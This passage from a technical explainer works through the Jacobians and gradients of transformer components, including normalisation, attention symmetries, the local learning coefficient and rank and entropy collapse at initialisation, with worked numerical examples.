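| 2 | 3 | 5.285 | 1.762 | 3.272 |
| 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1.762 | 0 |
| −6 | 3 | −0.045 | −0.015 | −0.037 |

In the second and third rows, the neuron contributes nothing to the output, but one of its weights has a sizeable derivative. A gated neuron can therefore receive a training signal while its activation is zero, unlike an inactive ReLU neuron. In the last row, the gate is nearly closed and all three derivatives are small but nonzero.

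A neuron's weights also have no natural scale. Multiplying its up weights by a factor and dividing its output weights by the same factor leaves the output unchanged, but divides the gradient for the up weights by that factor and multiplies the gradient for the output weights by it, as Kim shows in *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026).

### What normalisation does to a derivative

Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, introduced the form of normalisation that models such as Llama 3 use. RMS norm divides a token vector x by its root mean square r, then multiplies each entry by a trained weight, the gain γ. Leave the gain aside for a moment and change x by a small vector δ. The result x/r changes for two reasons. The numerator changes, which contributes δ/r. The size r also changes, by (x · δ)/(d r), where d is the width of the vector, and this rescales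 the whole result. Adding the two effects gives

```
r = √( (x_1² + … + x_d²) / d )

∂(x/r) / ∂x = (1/r) · ( I − x xᵀ / |x|² )
```

The matrix in brackets removes the component of the change along x, because that component only makes the vector longer or shorter, and normalisation undoes that. The factor in front divides the rest by the size of x.

For x = (3, 4), r is 3.536. A change of (0.3, 0.4) points along x, so the normalised vector stays the same. A change of (−0.4, 0.3) is perpendicular to x and passes through as (−0.113, 0.085). (In practice there is a small constant under the square root, which lets a tiny part of the change along x through.)

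Layer norm, the older method, subtracts the mean of the entries first. Its derivative therefore also removes any change that adds the same amount to every entry:

```
(1/s) · ( I − 1 1ᵀ / d − c cᵀ / |c|² )
```

where c is x minus its mean, s is the root mean square of c, and 1 is a vector of ones. RMS norm loses one direction out of d and layer norm loses two. At a width of several thousand that hardly matters, but it explains why the one-number head has no normalisation: RMS norm would turn every positive token into 1, and all derivatives through it would be zero.

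The gain multiplies the rows of these matrices. It is also a weight, and the derivative of each output entry with respect to its gain is the matching entry of the normalised vector.

Most current models normalise the inputs to attention and to the feed-forward network, so the formulas for their weights hold with the normalised vectors in place of X. Doubling a vector in the residual stream then leaves these local derivatives unchanged, and the eightfold growth of the query derivative comes from doubling the normalisation gain instead.

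The effect of weights in earlier layers has to pass through the normalisation, which shrinks it in proportion to the size of the stream vector. *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (Chen, Lin and Yao, 2026) argues that trained models make use of this. In many models, a large share of attention goes to the first token (an "attention sink"), and that token's vector often grows very large. Since the loss gradient for a value vector sums the errors of all positions that attend to it, the first token also collects an unusually large gradient. In four pretrained models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and two smaller ones trained for the paper, the gradient at the normalised input to attention was typically 10 to 100 times larger for the first token than for the next 31. RMS norm then reduced the gradient most where the token vector was largest, so the total gradient in the stream usually changed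 little.

Because this correlation alone would not show that the large vectors arise in response to the gradient, Chen and colleagues trained models with weakened gradients through the value vectors. The attention sinks remained, but the very large activations mostly disappeared, including in a control that altered only the backward pass. This is good evidence for their explanation, at least for the models they trained from scratch.

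Dividing by a vector's size r can also amplify the result when r is small. *Forward Pass Domain Adaptation (Without Cross-Layer Backpropagation)* (2026) caps 1/r for tokens with unusually small vectors, such as the beginning-of-sequence token at certain layers of OLMo-2.

### From one layer to the model's output

Suppose a weight matrix W in some layer changes slightly. The local parameter Jacobian gives the change in what that layer adds to the residual stream. Everything after that point has fixed weights and sees only a changed input, so its effect is an input Jacobian:

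```
∂(model output) / ∂W
   = (input Jacobian of everything later) · (local parameter Jacobian)
```

In the example, the rest of the layer consists of the feed-forward network and the skip path around it, which carries the stream forward unchanged. If the number entering the network rises by 1, the layer's output rises by 1 through the skip path and by 0.5 through the active neuron, so the input Jacobian is 1.5. Multiplying this by the head's query derivative of 0.542 gives the derivative of the layer's output with respect to w_q, which is 1.5 × 0.542 = 0.813.

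A deeper model has many such factors. Number the later additions to the stream 1 to n, and let J_k be the input Jacobian of addition k, including the normalisation in front of it:

```
J_final · (I + J_n) ⋯ (I + J_2) (I + J_1) · (local parameter Jacobian)
```

J_final covers the last normalisation and the unembedding matrix, which turns a stream vector into one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. Multiplying out the brackets gives one term for each route from the weight to the output. One route skips all later layers, some pass through a single attention or feed-forward step, and the rest pass through two or more. *Spike No More* bounds the size of one such bracket, for a SwiGLU network with random initial weights, by 1 for the skip path plus a term inversely proportional to the standard deviation of the stream vector.

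The original transformer normalises after each addition, so the skip path also passes through normalisation. Petrov and colleagues analyse this design, so in their formulas the derivative with respect to each weight in the layer includes a layer-norm Jacobian as a factor.

A change in W affects the vectors of all tokens, and attention heads in later layers can carry the change at an early token to the prediction at the end of the text. The parameter Jacobian of the last prediction therefore includes contributions from earlier tokens.

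This calculation needs the ordinary input Jacobian. *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (Golden, 2025) instead computes a "detached" Jacobian, which treats the normalisation denominators, gate values and attention weights as constants. Multiplying the detached Jacobian by the input vectors reproduces the model's output with a relative error of about one in a million, which the ordinary Jacobian does not do. For example, under RMS norm with x = (3, 4), the detached Jacobian is I/3.536, and multiplying it by x gives the correct output (0.849, 1.131), while the ordinary Jacobian times x is zero. The detached Jacobian describes how the output is composed, but predicting how the output will change requires the ordinary one. Using the detached version in the chain would lose the covariance terms of all later attention heads, the normalisation projections and the slopes of the gates.

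### The loss gradient as a sum of outer products

The loss gradient is easier to work out starting from the model's output. With the usual loss for predicting the next token, the derivative with respect to the logits is the vector of predicted probabilities, minus 1 at the correct token. If a model gives three tokens the probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the second is correct, the derivative is (0.7, −0.8, 0.1). Multiplying by the unembedding matrix gives a vector in the residual stream, which is the sum of the three tokens' unembedding vectors weighted by these numbers. Backpropagating through the final normalisation then removes the part of this gradient that lies along the stream vector, because lengthening the stream vector would not change the prediction.

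From there the signal travels back through the layers, each of which multiplies it by its transposed input Jacobian. Suppose it has reached a matrix W that computed z_i = Wᵀ x_i for every token i. Call x_i the incoming activation and let g_i, the backward signal, be the derivative of the loss with respect to z_i. Raising the weight in row k and column l by a small amount raises entry l of z_i by that amount times entry k of x_i. The loss gradient is therefore

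```
∂loss / ∂W = Σ_i x_i g_iᵀ
```

Each term is an outer product, a matrix that contains every entry of one vector multiplied by every entry of the other. The gradient (4, 5, −8, −10) in the first example was the outer product of the errors (1, −2) and the input (4, 5).

With u_i for the derivative of the loss with respect to the feed-forward output at token i, and h_i for the vector of pre-activations, the two gradients are

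```
W_2:   Σ_i  σ(h_i) u_iᵀ
W_1:   Σ_i  x_i ( σ′(h_i) ⊙ W_2 u_i )ᵀ
```

A training step thus changes a neuron's input weights by a combination of token vectors and its output weights by a combination of backward signals. *Backward Lens* (Katz, Belinkov and colleagues, 2024) uses this fact to translate gradients into words.

The attention matrices fit the same pattern. For W_V, the incoming activation is the token x_j, and the backward signal is the gradient of the loss with respect to that token's value vector. Summing the outer products over all tokens gives the sum of m_i u_iᵀ from the previous section, where u_i is the backward signal at the head's output. The terms are now grouped by the token that supplies the information instead of the token that receives it.

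Each token contributes one outer product to the gradient, and an outer product has rank one, so the gradient from a sequence of n tokens has rank at most n, as Katz and colleagues prove. For a prompt of 10 tokens and a matrix of 4,096 by 16,384, the gradient has 67 million entries, but 10 pairs of vectors with about 205,000 numbers in total determine it. In the last layer, the rank is one if the loss depends only on the prediction at the final token, because no later attention layer can carry the feed-forward network's outputs at other tokens to that position. The bound is useful for single prompts but usually not for training batches, which tend to contain far more tokens than the matrix has rows, because the rank cannot exceed the number of rows anyway.

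### Computing with the Jacobian without storing it

Lin (2025), in *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK*, calculates the size of the full parameter Jacobian for a model with 100 million weights and 100 outputs per input, evaluated on 1,000 inputs. The Jacobian has ten trillion entries, which take up 40,000 GB at four bytes each. Software instead computes products of the Jacobian with vectors, which come in two kinds.

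A Jacobian-vector product, J v, gives the first-order change in the outputs caused by a change v in the weights. It is computed forwards, alongside the model's own computation. In the example, changing w_q alone by 0.01 gives a first-order change of 0.00813 in the layer's output.

A vector-Jacobian product, Jᵀ u, starts from a weighting u of the outputs and gives the derivative of that weighted sum with respect to every weight at once. It runs backwards, and when u is the derivative of the loss with respect to the outputs, it is the loss gradient. The example has a single output, so one product with u = 1 gives its whole parameter Jacobian at the second token:

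| Weight | Derivative of the layer's output |
|---|---|
| w_q | 0.813 |
| w_k | 0.407 |
| w_v | 4.358 |
| w_o | 4.358 |
| Input weights of neurons 1 and 2 | 2.953 and 0 |
| Output weights of neurons 1 and 2 | 5.905 and 0 |

*Fast Finite Width Neural Tangent Kernel* (Novak, Sohl-Dickstein and Schoenholz, 2022) compares the time and memory needed for the forward and backward products. Both take time comparable to running the model once. The backward product needs more memory because it uses the activations in reverse order and has to store each one until then. Computing the full Jacobian takes one backward product per output or one forward product per weight. In Lin's case, each input would need 100 backward products or 100 million forward ones.

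Because backpropagation needs only the product of the incoming gradient and the Jacobian, the closed forms in this section can make training faster and less memory-intensive. For RMS norm, the software computes one inner product, subtracts a multiple of x, and divides by r, without building a d-by-d matrix. Hsu and colleagues merge such steps into single GPU programs, and report 20% higher training speed and 60% lower memory use on average than with the standard Hugging Face implementations. The computation for normalisation and feed-forward layers grows only linearly with the length of the text, in both the forward and backward passes, so *Multi-Layer Transformers Gradient Can be Approximated in Almost Linear Time* can concentrate on attention, whose exact computation grows quadratically.

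The two products can also be chained to compute J Jᵀ v, which Lin needs. Here v is a vector with one number per input and output, 100,000 in the case above. A backward product gives Jᵀ v, which has 100 million entries and fits into 0.4 GB, and a forward product then gives J(Jᵀ v). Repeating this a few dozen times is enough to approximate the leading eigenvectors of J Jᵀ without storing J.

Novak and colleagues save more by using the structure of the individual blocks. The Jacobian of y = Wx with respect to W is I ⊗ xᵀ, which for a square matrix of width 4,096 has 69 billion entries, nearly all of them zero. Their software stores only the 4,096 entries of x and the pattern in which they repeat.

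## Weight changes that leave the output unchanged

A null direction is a direction in weight space along which the output does not change to first order. If v lists a change to every weight and J is the parameter Jacobian, v is null when J v = 0. Some null directions follow from the architecture and exist for every input. Others depend on the data, because no input in a given set uses the weights being changed. Along some null directions, a larger step does change the output, so the Jacobian alone cannot show that a direction leaves the output exactly unchanged.

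### Symmetries that hold for every input

W_Q and W_K affect a head only through the product W_Q W_Kᵀ, and W_V and W_O only through W_V W_O. Invertible d_k-by-d_k matrices M and N can therefore be inserted so that they cancel:

```
(W_Q M)(W_K M⁻ᵀ)ᵀ = W_Q M M⁻¹ W_Kᵀ = W_Q W_Kᵀ
(W_V N)(N⁻¹ W_O)  = W_V W_O
```

In the one-number head, M is a single number. Doubling w_q to 1 and halving w_k to 0.5 leaves the output at 2.905. From the original weights, this kind of rescaling starts in the direction (0.5, −1) in (w_q, w_k), and the derivative of the output in that direction is zero: 0.5 × 0.542 − 1 × 0.271 = 0. The output stays exactly constant only along the curve w_q w_k = 0.5, so a straight step in that direction changes it slightly. Going from (0.5, 1) to (0.55, 0.9) lowers the product from 0.5 to 0.495 and the output by 0.0027.

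GPT-2 small, a language model with about 124 million weights, has 12 layers of 12 heads, each of width 64. M and N have 64² = 4,096 entries each, so the number of null directions is 12 × 12 × 2 × 4,096 = 1,179,648, just under 1% of the weights. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) starts from a theorem that, for almost all weights, an attention layer without rotary encoding or biases has no other symmetries except reordering the heads, which is a discrete change and so adds no null directions. *Equivariant Neural Functional Networks for Transformers* (2024) mentions scaling symmetries elsewhere in the transformer layer, in ReLU neurons and layer normalisation. These add far fewer directions, for example one per ReLU neuron.

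Rotary encoding removes most of the query-key symmetry. Its rotations come between W_Q and W_Kᵀ, so M and M⁻¹ cancel only if M commutes with every rotation. Tran and colleagues show that this leaves one scaling and one rotation for each pair of coordinates, or d_k directions instead of d_k². With rotary encoding, a model the shape of GPT-2 small would have 9,216 query-key null directions instead of 589,824. Rotary encoding does not affect the value-output symmetry. Tran and colleagues conclude that rotary attention can represent more functions with the same number of weights.

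*GaugeQuant* (2026) uses these symmetries to suppress outliers before storing a model at low precision, by rotating the value and output weights. It does not rotate the query and key weights because rotary encoding allows too few such rotations. Heads that share keys and values must all use the same value-output rotation.

The loss gradient is a linear combination of the rows of J, so it has no component along a null direction. In the one-number head, a small step of plain gradient descent therefore leaves w_q² − w_k² unchanged to first order, and the final split between the two weights depends on their initial values. *Symmetry Breaking in Transformers for Efficient and Interpretable Training* (2026) derives similar conserved quantities for gradient descent with momentum from the rotational symmetries of whole heads.

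### What the Jacobian's rank counts

The rank of J is the number of independent ways in which small weight changes can alter the outputs. *Functional dimension of feedforward ReLU neural networks* (2022) uses it to define a network's functional dimension, either at one input or over a set of inputs. For the one-number head with a causal mask on the sequence 1, 3, the Jacobian has two rows:

| Output at | w_q | w_k | w_v | w_o |
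|---|---|---|---|---|
| First token | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Second token | 0.542 | 0.271 | 2.905 | 2.905 |

Its rank is 2. Adding inputs cannot raise it, because the head's function depends on only two numbers, w_q w_k and w_v w_o. The other two of the four directions are the symmetries.

The rank doesn't identify the function, because almost any setting of these four weights gives rank 2, even when the outputs are very different. *What Does Model Growth Really Add?* (2026) proves more generally that, where the rank is constant, it gives the dimension of the set of nearby functions but not which of those functions the model computes. For example, the Jacobian of y = Wx with respect to W is the same for every W, even though the error can be arbitrarily large.

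### Directions that are null only on some data

If a ReLU neuron is inactive on every input in a dataset, all its weights are null on that dataset. More often, null directions arise because a matrix's inputs span only part of its input space. A head's W_Q in GPT-2 small has 768 × 64 = 49,152 weights. The 10 token vectors of a short prompt span at most 10 of the 768 dimensions, and changes to W_Q that act only on the other 758 have no effect. At least 758 × 64 = 48,512 directions are therefore null on this prompt. Most of them are no longer null on a large dataset, but each dimension that the activations never use still leaves 64 null directions.

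*Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) describes two more reasons a weight change can leave the output unchanged. Some directions in a matrix's output may have no effect on later layers. Parts of a layer may also be synchronised, such as two ReLU neurons that are active on exactly the same inputs, or two heads with the same attention pattern throughout the data. Two such heads of width 64 act as one head of width 128, whose value-output symmetry has 128² = 16,384 directions, 8,192 more than the two heads have separately. Bushnaq and colleagues don't expect exact synchronisation in real networks, so in practice such directions are only approximately null.

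A direction of this kind may stop being null on new text. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that weight decay, which pulls all weights towards zero during training, also shrinks weights that the data don't constrain, so the network would tend not to respond to activations in directions that never occurred in training. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) searches for directions that are null on some inputs but not others, treating them as candidate mechanisms.

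### A zero derivative with a real effect

Set w_q = w_k = 0 and keep w_v = w_o = 1. At the second token of 1, 3, the head attends equally to both tokens and outputs 2. The query and key derivatives each have the other weight as a factor, so both are zero. The mixed second derivative is not:

```
∂²output / ∂w_q ∂w_k  =  w_v · C · x_2  =  1 × 1 × 3  =  3
```

Changing either weight alone does not change the output, however large the change. Setting both to 0.1 raises the output to 2.03, and setting them to 0.1 and −0.1 lowers it to 1.97. The rank of the Jacobian drops from 2 to 1 at the original weights, although the head can still change its behaviour in two ways.

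The squared change in the output is about 9 w_q² w_k² here, which is zero whenever either weight is zero. Bushnaq and colleagues use the same form, w_1² w_2², as their example of free directions that interact. Starting from zero, either weight can change alone without affecting the output, but once one has changed, the other is no longer free. Counting null directions at the point where both weights are zero would suggest that neither matters, but together they count as one effective parameter.

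### What this means for interpreting weights

A suitable M can give any single entry of W_Q almost any value without changing the model's output, even with rotary encoding. An individual query weight therefore has no meaning by itself, and comparing its size with a key weight's is also meaningless. Such changes do affect the derivatives. In the example, doubling w_q and halving w_k lowers the query derivative from 0.542 to 0.271 and raises the key derivative from 0.271 to 0.542, so part of any difference in sensitivity between the two blocks comes from how their weights are scaled.

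In attention, W_Q and W_K can change without changing W_Q W_Kᵀ, and W_V and W_O can change without changing W_V W_O, so one can study these products instead, as Elhage and colleagues do. To compare the weights of two separately trained models, one must also align their heads and bases. Other weight changes leave the output unchanged only on the data, and no simple product removes them. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that these changes hide much of a network's structure, and propose looking for a description of the network that stays the same under them.

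They also hope the number of remaining directions measures how much machinery the network uses. That requires a counting method that handles crosses and nearly null directions.

### The local learning coefficient

Singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed for models where many weight settings give the same function, measures volume instead of counting directions. Take all weight settings near a minimum whose loss exceeds the minimum by less than ε. As ε shrinks, so does their volume:

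```
V(ε)  ≈  c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1)
```

The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient, and m, the multiplicity, is a smaller correction. A few cases show how it counts:

| Loss near the minimum | Number of weights | λ |
|---|---|---|
| u² | 1 | 1/2 |
| u⁴ | 1 | 1/4 |
| does not depend on u | 1 | 0 |
| u² + v² | 2 | 1 |
| u² v² | 2 | 1/2 |

If all d weights matter and the loss is quadratic in each direction, λ is d/2, so 2λ acts as an effective number of parameters. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) proves that λ is half the Jacobian's rank where that rank is constant and the loss measures the change in the model's predictions. The one-number head therefore has λ = 1 at its usual weights. At w_q = w_k = 0, half the rank is 1/2, but λ is still 1 because the volume includes the effect of moving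 both weights together.

Bushnaq and colleagues change this definition in two ways to make it useful for interpretability. They replace the training loss with a behavioural loss, the average squared difference between the outputs of the changed and the original network, because two different functions can have the same training loss. They also stop at a finite ε, since differences smaller than the noise left over from training are not worth explaining. The value of λ can then depend on ε. For the loss 0.01w² + w⁴, λ is about 1/4 when ε is well above 0.0002 and about 1/2 when it is well below. They acknowledge that how to choose ε is an open problem.

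The theory also predicts that a Bayesian learner with n training examples favours the region of weight space with the lowest n × loss + λ log n, up to smaller terms. Among solutions with equal loss, it prefers the one with the lowest λ, which *Patterning* (2026) describes as a preference for simpler solutions. If one solution has a λ lower by 10 but a loss higher by 0.01, the learner prefers it up to about 9,100 examples and prefers the lower-loss solution beyond that. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) derives exact coefficients for shallow quadratic networks and applies this trade-off to grokking, in which a network generalises long after it has fitted its training data. However, networks are trained by gradient descent, and its link to Bayesian inference is still mostly an analogy.

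Skalse argues in *my criticism of singular learning theory*, a 2023 Alignment Forum essay, that none of this explains why neural networks generalise, because λ depends on how a model writes its functions in terms of weights. Skalse's example is a polynomial of degree four whose coefficients are products of one to five weights. The volume formula gives λ = 5/2 for every polynomial in this model, from zero to a full quartic, so λ doesn't favour the simple ones. In other models, λ can even favour a more complex function. If a line through the origin has slope 1 + θ³, a slope of 1 is favoured over a slope of 0 because its λ is lower (1/6 rather than 1/2).

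Defenders replied that the polynomial has the same symmetries at all weights, while neural networks gain extra ones when they compute something simple. In a ReLU network, for example, the point where two linear pieces meet can move without changing the output once the pieces line up. Skalse granted that this is probably true of neural networks, but argued that the theory then takes this fact about their architecture as given. I think the objection succeeds against λ as an explanation of generalisation. It is much weaker against using λ to compare checkpoints of one model, which share an architecture.

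### Measurements on trained networks

Nobody can compute the volume directly for a large network. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2025) introduced an estimator that scales to such networks. It takes noisy gradient steps around the trained weights, with a pull back towards them, and averages the rise in loss, which is smaller when more directions are free.

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, tracked this estimate while training a two-layer attention-only language model with about 3 million weights. They divided training at the plateaus of the curve and then looked for changes in the model:

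| Training steps | What the model learned |
|---|---|
| 0–900 | which token tends to follow the current one |
| 900–6,500 | common sequences of three or four tokens, and the use of position |
| 6,500–8,500 | heads that attend to the previous token |
| 8,500–17,000 | induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it |

Hoogland and colleagues found no significant change in a fifth stage. The estimate fell during the third stage, and they could not fully explain the drop. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) computed a separate estimate for each head in the same kind of model, and found that the curves start out similar and then diverge by type of head. This is encouraging, since the estimator isn't given any information about what each head does. But Hoogland and colleagues looked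 for matching changes after they had set the stage boundaries, which makes a match easier to find, and they don't claim to have shown a causal link.

The clearest evidence that the number of effective directions depends on the task comes from much smaller networks. In *Functional Degeneracy in Neural Networks*, Matveev, Esser and colleagues (2026) trained "student" networks of different widths to imitate a fixed "teacher". They counted how many directions they had to keep, starting with those that most affected behaviour, to recover a given performance. Each added neuron brought 21 weights, but raised the count by 10.8 while the student was narrower than the teacher and by only 1.7 after that. On handwritten digits (MNIST), however, the count kept growing with width. The number of weights left after pruning kept growing in both settings. Pruning deletes single weights or neurons, so it doesn't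 expose redundancy in directions that mix weights from across the network.

*Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) tested the volume formula's prediction that a model with a higher λ should need more bits per weight. In Pythia language models of up to 6.9 billion weights, the team measured how coarsely they could round the weights before the loss rose by 0.5. Over much of training, the number of rounding levels required grew linearly with the estimated λ, with R² of about 0.98. But both quantities rise during training, and plotting the number of levels against the training step gives a similar curve, so the fit is weaker evidence than its R² suggests. Urdshals and colleagues also acknowledge that their estimates of λ depend on the sampler's settings and that the values, in the hundreds for models with millions to billions of weights, are unrealistic.

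Ji and colleagues found that in Pythia-1B, the standard sampler moves each weight by several times its typical size and changes the model's predictions, so it no longer measures the neighbourhood of the trained model. Pulling the weights back towards their trained values strongly enough to prevent this leaves the data with almost no influence on the result. For each of the model's 144 heads and feed-forward networks at 154 checkpoints, they instead accepted only weight changes that preserved the predictions. In that region the loss was almost perfectly quadratic. At one typical setting, the quartic term changed the estimate by a median of 0.032%, so the estimate was in effect a count of directions that the Jacobian already determines. The count kept rising as they measured more finely, with no natural stopping point, so this model has no single number of effective directions.

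Ji and colleagues then compared these measurements with a circuit of 26 components for matching brackets, which they had identified separately by intervening on the model. At the end of training, components with higher estimated coefficients also tended to be more important, as measured by removing them. The rank correlation was 0.64, but only 0.16 on natural text with brackets. During training, changes in the number of directions correlated with changes in importance for components outside the circuit (0.47) but hardly at all for those in it (0.09). Ji and colleagues explain this by proposing that a circuit component becomes more important by having a larger effect along directions that already matter, which adds nothing to the count.

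## Why query, key and value weights differ in sensitivity

A head's value derivative depends on the mean of the tokens, and its query and key derivatives depend on their spread. Noci and colleagues calculated the average size of these derivatives at the start of training, when the weights are still random. They used the result to explain why very deep transformers can fail to train and why plain gradient descent works badly on them.

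### Expected sizes at the start of training

The difficulty is the softmax, because its average over random scores has no simple formula. Noci and colleagues therefore assume uniform attention, in which every token gives attention 1/n to each of the n tokens. All positions then share one mean x̄ and one covariance C. The weights are independent random numbers with mean zero and variance σ_v² for the values and σ_k² for the queries and keys. There is no mask, and W_O is merged into W_V. The squared norm of a Jacobian block, which is the sum of its squared entries, is then on average

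```
value weights:   d · n · |x̄|²
query weights:   σ_v² σ_k² d · |X|² · |C|²
```

The value block is AX ⊗ I. Under uniform attention, each of the n rows of AX is x̄, and the Kronecker product with the identity repeats each row d times. The query block is X ⊗ W_Vᵀ C W_K / √d_k. Its squared norm is the product of the squared norms of its two factors. Averaged over random W_V and W_K, |W_Vᵀ C W_K|² becomes σ_v² σ_k² d d_k |C|², and the d_k cancels with the 1/d_k from the squared scaling factor. The key block has the same expected squared norm as the query block.

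Noci and colleagues prove that attention becomes uniform when d_k goes to infinity while the token width d stays fixed. In real heads d_k is much smaller than d, so the size of the scores is a better guide to how uniform attention is. The score between tokens i and j has mean zero and standard deviation σ_k² |x_i| |x_j|. If the tokens have length one and the weights have variance 1/d, the standard deviation is 1/d and attention is almost exactly uniform. If normalisation has given the tokens length √d, the standard deviation is 1, and a token whose score is one standard deviation above average gets 7.4 times as much attention as a token one standard deviation below. BERT and GPT-2 initialise their weights with standard deviation 0.02. For normalised tokens of width 768, this gives the scores a standard deviation of 0.31 and lowers the ratio to 1.8. In simulations, the formulas matched gradients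 from automatic differentiation well, and more closely for smaller inputs.

The dependence on the tokens is easier to see if their entries are Gaussian with variance σ_x² and every pair of tokens has the same correlation ρ. With d_k = d and weights of variance 1/d, the squared norms become

```
value weights:   σ_x² · d² · (1 + ρ(n − 1))
query weights:   σ_x⁶ · d(n + d) · (1 − ρ)² · (n − 1)/n
```

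The value norm is linear in the size of the tokens and the query norm is cubic, which is the eightfold growth from doubling the tokens in another form. Noci and colleagues see this as a reason why normalisation helps, since it fixes σ_x at 1. Correlation has opposite effects on the two blocks. For 100 tokens of width 512 and σ_x = 1:

| Correlation ρ | Squared norm, value weights | Squared norm, query weights | Value norm ÷ query norm |
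|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 262,000 | 310,000 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 13,200,000 | 77,600 | 13 |
| 0.9 | 23,600,000 | 3,100 | 87 |

The value weights are not always more sensitive than the query weights. With uncorrelated tokens, the two are about equally sensitive, and on sequences much longer than d, the query weights are more sensitive. Large imbalances arise when tokens resemble one another.

### Rank collapse

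Noci and colleagues prove that in the extreme case, rank collapse, the loss gradients for the query and key weights are zero. By the chain rule, the norm of each gradient is at most the norm of the local Jacobian times the norms of all later factors. The later factors have a finite average, and the local Jacobian is zero because it has C as a factor and C is zero. The result holds even when attention is not uniform.

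The theorem correctly requires the tokens to be identical. The discussion before it suggests that X only needs to have rank one, meaning that all tokens are multiples of one vector. The one-number head is a counterexample, since its sequence 1, 3 has rank one but a nonzero query derivative of 0.542.

Under rank collapse, the value gradient does not vanish, and neither does the gradient that flows back to earlier layers. If tokens are still distinct in the first layers, training could therefore change those layers until tokens are distinct in the later layers too. Noci and colleagues found that in translation models that normalise after each addition (post-norm), deeper networks had more trouble recovering from rank collapse this way, even with the Adam optimiser.

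Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas proved in 2021 that stacked attention layers without skip connections lead to rank collapse extremely fast, and that skip connections prevent it. Noci and colleagues show that skip connections only delay it. Their argument is short if each token is split into a shared part, the mean x̄, and an individual part, its difference from the mean. Uniform attention adds the same vector to every token, so it does not change the individual parts. If the attention output is multiplied by α before it is added to the residual stream, the expected squared length of the shared part grows by a factor of 1 + α². A feed-forward network without its nonlinearity scales both parts equally. The ratio of shared to individual squared length therefore grows by a factor of 1 + α² per layer.

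A sequence of 100 orthogonal tokens of equal length starts with a ratio of 1 to 99. With α = 1 the ratio doubles at every layer, and the average correlation reaches 0.39 after 6 layers and 0.98 after 12.

The proposed remedy is to scale the additions to the stream by 1/√L in a network of L layers. The ratio then grows by a factor of (1 + 1/L) per layer, so its total growth is at most a factor of e ≈ 2.7, however deep the network is. In the example, the correlation after 12 layers is 0.016. The proof doesn't cover ReLU, for which exact formulas over many layers are not available.

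Normalising each layer's inputs (pre-norm) also slows the collapse. The residual stream grows with depth while the layers' inputs stay the same size, so each layer's output changes the stream by a smaller fraction.

### Entropy collapse and a map of trainable settings

In *Two Failure Modes of Deep Transformers and How to Avoid Them*, Giorlandino and Goldt (2025) drop the assumption of uniform attention and instead let the sequence length T go to infinity. They describe the initial size of the query and key weights by β, defined so that the scores of normalised tokens have standard deviation β√(log T).

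With this scaling, the highest of T random scores is about √2 β log T, and its exponential is T to the power √2 β. The sum of all T exponentials is about T to the power 1 + β²/2, as long as many tokens contribute to it. The two powers are equal at β = √2. Below this value no single token matters, and attention spreads over more and more tokens as the sequence gets longer. Above it, a few top scores make up most of the sum. For tokens with correlation ρ, the critical value is

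```
β_c = √( 2 / (1 − ρ) )
```

Y, the sum of the squared attention weights of one position, measures how concentrated attention is. In the limit, Y is 0 below β_c and 1 − β_c/β above it. At β = 2 with uncorrelated tokens, Y is 0.29, about what equal attention on three or four tokens would give.

When attention is spread out, it outputs nearly the same average at every position, which leads to rank collapse unless the skip connection is strong enough. Concentrated attention keeps the tokens distinct but leads to entropy collapse, in which the random initial weights determine the few tokens that each position attends to, and these choices are hard to unlearn. Zhai and colleagues linked such low-entropy attention to unstable training in 2023. A stronger skip connection does not help with entropy collapse because it does not change the attention pattern.

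Tracking ρ and the token length from layer to layer gives a diagram of trainable settings, which Giorlandino and Goldt computed for a post-norm BERT with 60 layers. One axis is β and the other is the strength of the attention skip connection, the factor that multiplies the stream before the attention output is added. Everything above β = √2 is in entropy collapse. Below it, a weak skip connection gives rank collapse and a strong one gives a trainable network. The required strength increases with depth, whereas the limit on β does not depend on depth. They tested the diagram by training on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories, for one epoch:

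| Layers | β | Skip strength | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.02 | 1.5 and 2 | trains |
| 60 | 0.02 | 1 | fails, rank collapse |
| 12 | 1.8 | 1, 1.5 and 2 | fails, entropy collapse |

The entropy-collapse runs used only 12 layers so that rank collapse couldn't be the cause. The value β = 0.02 corresponds to the default initialisation in the Hugging Face library, so a standard model starts far from entropy collapse. An ordinary skip connection of strength 1 is too weak at this depth.

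The ratio argument above explains roughly where the boundary lies. With their value weights, which have variance 0.2/d, attention multiplies the ratio of shared to individual squared length by 1 + 0.2/α² per layer, where α is now the skip strength. Over 60 layers, that is a factor of about 56,000 for α = 1, 170 for α = 1.5 and 19 for α = 2. The ReLU network increases the similarity further.

Giorlandino and Goldt also derive the size of the query and key gradients without assuming uniform attention. The gradients again vanish if the tokens are identical. With their scaling, the gradients also vanish below β_c when the tokens are all different, because Y goes to zero. Random high-dimensional tokens are all about equally far apart, so hardly any two differ from the mean in the same direction, and the variance in each direction shrinks as the sequence grows. The variance doesn't shrink this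 way when tokens form groups, which is why the query derivative stays at 3 for any sequence length in the earlier example, where half the tokens are 1 and half are 3.

This also resolves an apparent paradox in the results, where small initial weights make gradients vanish and large ones cause entropy collapse. Gradients still reach the embeddings through the skip connections, and the first update already breaks the symmetric arrangement of the tokens.

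The theory is for encoders, in which every token can attend to every other. With a causal mask, early tokens attend to too few others to collapse, so only the later part of a long sequence collapses. Giorlandino and Goldt also tried subtracting the mean over the sequence from the attention output, which removes exactly the shared vector that uniform attention would add. In preliminary runs with 30 layers, models with this change trained in settings where standard attention failed.

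### Is this why transformers need Adam?

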